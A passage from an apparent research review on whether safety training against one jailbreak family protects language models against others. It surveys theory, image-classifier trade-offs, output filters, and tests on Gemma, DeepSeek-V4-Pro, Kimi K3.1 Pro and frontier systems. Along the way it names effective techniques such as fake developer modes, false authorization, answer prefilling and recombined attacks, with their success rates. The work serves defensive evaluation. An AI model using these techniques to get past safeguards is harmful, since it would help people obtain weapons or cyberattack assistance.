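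Wolf and colleagues assume that each new sentence drawn from the harmful source raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than β on average. Some prompt of n sentences must then multiply the odds by more than e^(βn).

They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the harmful source averages γ or less after every possible prompt, where γ is below zero. Their theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, with a length of:

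(1/β) × [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences

Suppose w is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the harmful source a thousand times less likely, so that w is one in a billion, the formula gives 4.9 and the attacker needs five sentences, one more than before.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/w) at 18 to 30 for Llama models. With the same ε, these values give a predicted prompt length of two to seven sentences. Prompts of about that length did change the behaviour of Llama 2 13B Chat. But the behaviours they tested were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from dangerous instructions. They also could not separate the harmful source from the rest of a real model, so they used a version of the model fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for that source.

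The theorem requires more than a behaviour that a model still shows with some probability, although the paper summarizes it as if that were enough. The argument depends on a harmful source that stays harmful after every prompt, and on evidence for that source that keeps building up with each sentence. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in a million, at random, whatever the prompt, still shows the behaviour, but no prompt makes it more likely.

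Training could make either assumption false. For example, a model might learn to treat a long series of harmful dialogues as a reason to refuse. Ackerman and Panickssery's training seems to have had this effect, at least at the lengths they tested. The power law that Anil and colleagues measured looks more consistent with training that lowered w without changing β.

Training that removed the harmful source completely would also escape this result, because w would be zero and the formula would give an infinite prompt length. Lowering w would be enough if the required prompt no longer fit in the context window, but with β at 5 and room for 1,000 sentences, w would have to be below roughly e^(−5000). Developers can't measure w in a real model, so they couldn't confirm that they had succeeded.

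Safety training may even help the attacker in one respect. In the Llama 2 tests, β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the model before safety training. If that holds generally, log(1/w) has to become about five times larger to keep the attacker's prompt as long as before. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

None of this rules out transfer between families, since a model trained on one family could resist every known family and still be vulnerable to some long prompt. The theorem does not explain why some families would work better than others. In a conversation, it guarantees success only if the attacker writes more text than a single prompt would need, because the model's safe replies count as evidence for the safe source. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, people talking to the models over several turns were far more successful than automated single-message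 attacks.

Other impossibility proofs have similar gaps. *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives a minimum probability that an attacker with limited control over the prompt can find a jailbreak. This minimum rises as the attacker gains more control. The paper doesn't compare a model before and after training on a particular attack.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that a model can't exactly meet two different requirements, one on harmful inputs and one on harmless ones, if the quantity they concern varies smoothly enough between the two kinds of input. The proof doesn't rule out meeting them approximately. A steep S-shaped curve is just as smooth, and it can stay within a millionth of 0 on one side and of 1 on the other, which would be close enough for a developer.

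### When robustness to one attack costs robustness to another

A stronger reason to doubt transfer comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that protection against one kind of disturbance can conflict with protection against another. Their proof uses an artificial task in which a classifier sorts inputs into two equally common classes. Each input has one strong clue, a number that is usually +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and many weak clues that are each very slightly correlated with the correct class.

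Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time, and there are also 10,000 weak clues that each average 0.02 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 1. One attacker can change every clue by up to 0.04. The other can change the clues by a total of up to 2, and can apply all of it to a single clue.

| Accuracy | Uses only the strong clue | Adds up the weak clues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 98% |
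| Small change to every number | 95% | 2% |
| One large change | 0% | 98% |

The small changes can't flip the strong clue, but together they reverse the sum of the weak ones. The single large change flips the strong clue and hardly affects the sum. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can get around this:

(error under small changes + error under one large change) / 2 ≥ 1/2

A classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves 1/2. The paper also proves nearly the same conflict between small changes to an image and rotations of it. Both proofs assume that no clue in the data survives both attacks, and that each attack is just strong enough to destroy one kind of clue. The paper notes that real data are much more complicated.

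The conflict was much milder on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, an ordinary classifier got nothing right under either type of change. Training against changes with a limited total raised accuracy to 66% under those changes and 53% under small changes everywhere. Training against small changes everywhere raised it to 71% under those changes but only about 19% under changes with a limited total. Training on both gave 61% against whichever attack worked better on each image, about 5 points below what two separate models could achieve. So training on both did lose some accuracy, but a lot of protection transferred between the two types of change, more in one direction than the other, as in Yun and colleagues' grid of attackers.

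A classifier trained on both small changes and rotations was right 66% of the time when the attacker had to choose one of them, but 56% of the time when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

Later work on images was mostly discouraging, but it also found ways to improve transfer. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test that included four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not trained on. In the earlier grid where elastic warping transferred badly, Kang and colleagues found that training on attacks that limited the overall size of a change, rather than the change to each pixel, gave slightly less protection against per-pixel changes but more against every other type.

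*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) discusses the same two attacks as the conflict theorem. For a common class of image networks, a model that resists both also resists a whole range of attacks in between, but it is difficult to get one model to resist both.

### How far the comparison with language holds

The error in the conflict theorem includes mistakes on both classes, so a classifier gains nothing by always giving the same answer. But a chatbot that always refuses has an attack success rate of zero against every family of jailbreaks. Protection against two kinds of jailbreak could therefore conflict without the conflict showing up in attack success rates, because the model could resist both by refusing more harmless requests. Researchers would have to hold the over-refusal rate fixed to see the conflict.

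Jailbreaks also differ from the artificial data in that an attacker who wants useful harmful help has to leave enough of the request intact for the model to work out what to write. A model that relied on that information could in principle resist every family of jailbreak. However, disturbed photographs also keep such a clue, since people can usually still recognize them, and classifiers often fail to use it. Training may likewise teach a language model to rely on something else.

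Park and colleagues' patches against GCG and formal-logic attacks made the model answer more of the plainly toxic prompts. This is the clearest sign that protecting a language model against some attacks can conflict with protecting it against others. The conflict was probably avoidable, because other methods have reduced the success of several families of attack at once.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, come closest to a general theory of when protection carries over. They study attackers who can use everything in the training attack and more, and prove a bound of this form:

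loss under the new attack − loss under the training attack ≤ constant × V

V measures how far the new attack can move a model's internal features, averaged over inputs. Protection should therefore carry over if the new attack barely changes those features. This is another version of the fading hypothesis.

A developer can't measure V, how far an attack can move a model's features, for an attack they haven't seen. Dai and colleagues therefore look for a rule that limits V under the unseen attack based on V under the training attack. They prove that such a rule exists for simple linear features and certain families of small input changes, but not for every pair of attacks. Penalizing feature movement during training raised one image classifier's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could also warp the image, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%.

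It is hard to see what the rule would be for language. A limit on the size of an image attack determines every picture it can produce, but nobody has a similar description of all the ways to persuade a model or disguise a request. A cipher or a story may also have to change a model's activations a great deal for the model to understand it. That would make V large, and the bound would then guarantee very little.

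The most favorable theorem avoids this problem by keeping the attack the same. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers a simplified transformer trained on many classification tasks with adversarially perturbed inputs. It proves that on a new task, the model approaches the best robustness any classifier could have, using only unperturbed examples in the prompt. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data. The closest parallel in jailbreaks is protection that extends to new harmful subjects, which experiments have found much easier to achieve than protection against new ways of asking.

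Theory therefore allows protection to transfer between jailbreak families but doesn't yet predict that it will. The impossibility results are compatible with a model that resists many families and still fails on some prompt, and the conflict theorem applies only where no clue survives both attacks. The positive results hold only if the new attack is of the same kind as the old one or moves the model's features by a limited amount. The learning-theory guarantee in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) has the same limit. It covers future attacks by the particular attacker used in training, and the paper leaves open whether a guarantee could cover a whole family of attackers.

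## The record of deployed models facing old and new attacks

Each new chatbot release is an informal test of its developer's safety training. If that training gives the model a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, the model should resist attacks invented after it was trained. If the training only patches individual attacks, old attacks should stop working while new ones keep succeeding.

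Comparing successive releases can show which published attacks have stopped working and whether people still find new ones, but it is much less useful for explaining why. Companies keep their training data secret, so an attack that looks new to a model may have been in its training set. A new release usually also differs from the last one in size and ability. Commercial chatbots may also have filters that check each prompt before the model reads it, or each answer before the user sees it, so the model itself may not be what stopped an attack.

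### Filters outside the model

For a model behind filters, the attack success rate is a product:

success rate of the system = share of prompts that pass the filters × share of those that get a harmful answer

Suppose an attack works half the time, and the company then adds a filter that blocks 80% of these prompts before they reach the model. The attack's success rate falls from 50% to 10%. An outside tester may conclude that the company has trained the model to refuse the attack, although the model hasn't changed.

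An input filter can fail to generalize in the same way as a model's refusals. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried past-tense requests on two early versions of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, OpenAI's input filters blocked 78% of the direct harmful requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The models' own refusals didn't make up for this. With 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% to o1-mini. A stricter judge put both figures at 50%, and many of the answers were vaguer than an attacker would want.

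Testers could measure the two factors separately if companies gave them the model without its protections. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety results both before and after adding protections. The researchers had no access to unprotected versions of the four models they studied, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they had to estimate the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. Without results from the unprotected model, nobody outside the company can calculate a relative reduction.

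### Old prompts and new searches

Published prompts tend to stop working. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna had almost stopped working by the time of GPT-4o, although requests phrased in the past tense still succeeded. More recently, the cloud provider Ubicloud tested four models on stored GCG and PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, and none of the prompts worked on three of the models.

Replaying a stored prompt is a much weaker test than running the attack again to generate new prompts, so these results are weaker evidence for patching than they seem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

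### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models have open weights, so researchers can run them without outside filters and test several generations in the same way. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran a new search for attacks on each of four generations, then replayed the attacks on the others.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps a grid with one cell for each combination of attack strategy, encoding and harmful subject. The grid covers six strategies, including role play and claims of authority, and six encodings, one of which is no encoding. In each round the algorithm alters and recombines stored attacks, and a new attack replaces the one in its cell if a judge scores it higher. The search therefore keeps many kinds of attack instead of settling on one that works.

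Mitra ran the search three times per model. The success rate is the share of stored attacks that got a harmful answer, so it isn't directly comparable with rates that count harmful requests.

| Harmful answers (%) | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Attacks evolved against the same model | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
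| – on cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| – on misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Attacks evolved against other generations | 4.7–7.9 | at most 7.9 | 4.5–6.7 | 1.4–2.8 |

The first version of the study gave much higher success rates, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. In November 2026, Mitra relabelled these as non-refusal rates and counted only harmful answers as successes. The difference is large because the models often neither refused nor gave any harmful help. Some of those answers probably came from a model that hadn't decoded the request, since the grid included so many encoded requests.

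Gemma 4 was the most robust generation by either measure. The first version took this, together with the results of replaying attacks, as a sign that the newer defences generalize. The replayed attacks are the weakest part of that case, because they rarely worked in either direction. Only 2.4% of the attacks evolved against Gemma 3 got a harmful answer from Gemma 4, and those evolved against the three later generations succeeded at most 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1. Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against the weaknesses of models it hadn't built yet, so the low rate on Gemma 4 doesn't show that Google fixed the weaknesses that the Gemma 3 attacks exploited.

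Replayed attacks did worse than plain requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The comparison is rough because the mix of subjects differed, but it seems a disguise that helps an attack on one model often hinders it on another. Mitra now considers the replay results weaker evidence that safety gains generalize than the first version suggested.

The refusals provide slightly better evidence. Gemma 4 failed to refuse only 14% to 18% of the attacks evolved against other generations, while Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 failed to refuse between 44% and 52%. Either Gemma 4 detects many more disguised harmful requests, or it refuses more of everything that looks odd. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would have distinguished the two, but Mitra didn't do this. Role play, false authority and Base64 had also been public for years when Google trained Gemma 4, so none of these types of attack was clearly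 held out of its training.

The fresh searches are more informative. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, success rates fell by a relative 63% for evolved attacks and 59% for plain requests. Patches for particular disguises would have lowered the success rate of evolved attacks much more than that of plain requests. The similar reductions are consistent with a model that has become more reluctant to give harmful answers, whether or not the request is disguised.

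Gemma 4's reluctance varied by subject, though. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime almost stopped working, but more than half of those asking for misinformation still succeeded. The search could use the same strategies and encodings for both subjects, so those can't explain the difference. In training experiments, refusals have usually spread more easily to new subjects than to new ways of asking. Google may have trained Gemma 4 to be stricter about cybercrime, since a company can reasonably decide that working malware does more damage than a misleading article.

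Protection can also get worse between versions. Attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 in every run, and Gemma 3 gave about twice as many harmful answers to plain requests. It was the first Gemma model that could process images, and Mitra suspects that the changes this required disrupted the earlier safety training. A different mix of training data could also explain these results, as could greater ability, because a more capable model can give more harmful answers.

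All of these figures are uncertain. Each model was run only three times, so even if every run of one model scored higher than every run of another, the p-value would be 0.10. The judge was a small Llama model, and a larger one agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra rechecked, including 6 of the 9 on misinformation.

### Jailbreaks that outlast a release

Some old jailbreaks still work on new models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. But a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request, with about 15 minutes of effort.

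In this jailbreak, the user pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode for developers. Prompts like this are among the oldest jailbreaks, and in 2023 Zhang and colleagues trained small models to resist many of them. Two other attacks on V4-Pro each succeeded 99.6% of the time. One used an invented user with special authorization, and the other supplied the beginning of the model's answer. The jailbroken model was nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as it was normally.

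The public jailbreak succeeded against V4-Pro 100% of the time, so the model's refusals of direct requests can't have reduced its success at all. This need not contradict the controlled experiments in which training on plain requests made many jailbreaks less successful. Those experiments averaged over many weaker attacks, whereas this result is about some of the strongest available, because people share jailbreaks that work and testers report the attacks that expose a weakness.

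The DeepSeek result shows that releasing a more capable model does not by itself stop a known attack. It is not evidence that patches fail to carry over, because there may have been no patch. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards did not address the public jailbreak. Because anyone can download the weights of V4-Pro, DeepSeek can't fix the copies people already have.

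Kimi K3.1 Pro, a second Chinese model, has a similar weakness. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers began its answers with a single fixed text, it complied with up to 99.4%.

This attack is closely related to the agreeable openings that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4, and its success fits their prediction that larger models would still have competing objectives. K3.1 Pro may have learned little about how to stop an answer it has started, a weakness that circuit breakers were meant to fix.

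The attack requires writing part of the model's answer, which ordinary chat users can't do. A company that runs the model can stop offering this option. This would block the attack on the company's service without changing the model's refusals, and an outside tester might mistake the change for better training. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers could still use the attack.

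US and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier model than K3.1 Pro. Their evaluation, published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. Refusals have to carry over to this format too, so K3.1 Pro's near-perfect refusal of direct questions doesn't tell us how it would behave as an agent. The evaluation also suggests that K3's weak safeguards mattered less than they would in a stronger model. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

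### Recombining known attacks

Some leading systems are harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four systems under identical conditions in July 2026. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software to recombine them, and sent the systems several hundred thousand prompts. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

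An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and one that worked only in cybersecurity cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The two strong results are hard to explain if every patch covers only the exact attack it was made for. Recombining parts of known jailbreaks produces far more attacks than a developer could train on one by one, and combinations of familiar techniques have beaten other models, such as gpt-oss-20b. Some part of these two systems' defenses must therefore work against combinations their developers had not seen.

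That something may be the filters and monitors around the model rather than the model's own disposition to refuse. FAR.AI tested each model together with these safeguards, and it credits the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. A filter that checks the answer has an easier task than the model, because it doesn't have to recognize a disguised request in the prompt. If the answer contains instructions for a weapon in plain language, the filter can block it regardless of which attack produced it. Such a system could resist a new attack family even if the model's refusal training had not generalized at all.

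The test also didn't include any new families of attack, which a test of cross-family transfer would need. FAR.AI built its attacks from known parts and says every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack for which defences already exist. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may resist the combinations because their developers defended against each part.

OpenAI may also have learned from earlier rounds of testing. In 2025, FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than earlier OpenAI models such as o3 against requests about weapons of mass destruction, and that FAR.AI's testing had led OpenAI to make fixes. Building defences against a tester's attacks improves safety, but it also makes that tester's later tests less independent than they look, so the record is harder to interpret.

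The threshold for a universal jailbreak also excludes some partial failures. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about biology would not count, although anyone using it would usually get what they wanted. The costs are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some of the models, human expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

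Anthropic's recent releases come closest to separating a model from its filters. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these subjects, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organizations. The next versions, released in November, are also a single model with two sets of safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

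Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But in its tests of harmful requests made in a single message, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. An audit also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. One of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on this kind of claim.

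So a system can remain hard to jailbreak while the model inside it becomes slightly worse at refusing. Comparing the two findings doesn't show how much the filters contributed, because the jailbreak finding concerns cybersecurity, while the harmful requests covered everything Anthropic's usage policy forbids and probably weren't mostly jailbreaks. Still, anyone who saw only Fable's resistance to jailbreaks might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at refusing.

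Written instructions can provide further protection. On its own website, Anthropic gives the model safety instructions before each conversation, and these improved its handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues' safety-first instruction similarly helped ChatGPT.

The arrangement also changes where over-refusal occurs. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Fable 5.1's filters block some of them because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities. The filters block harmless requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Testing the model alone for over-refusal would miss the requests blocked by the filters, and testing the whole system against jailbreaks can't isolate the model's own resistance.

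Vetted organizations could learn more by running the same attacks on both Mythos and Fable. If a new attack worked on 40% of cybersecurity requests to Mythos and 2% of those to Fable, Fable's filters would have cut the success rate by 95%, provided that Mythos had no cybersecurity filters switched on. This comparison would not measure whether training against one family of attacks protects against others, because both products come from the same training.

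Anthropic has also used its filters to patch individual jailbreaks. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls. Because the classifier stops nearly all attempts, the technique's success rate against Fable 5 is now weak evidence of whether the model itself would refuse it.

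The 99% figure is the filter's version of r(A→A), and variants of the technique may get past the filter more often. Against Peng and colleagues' trained filter, unseen variants kept 16 times as much of their original success as known attacks did. If Anthropic's classifier is weaker against variants by a similar factor, an attacker would gain far more from changing the technique than from repeating it.
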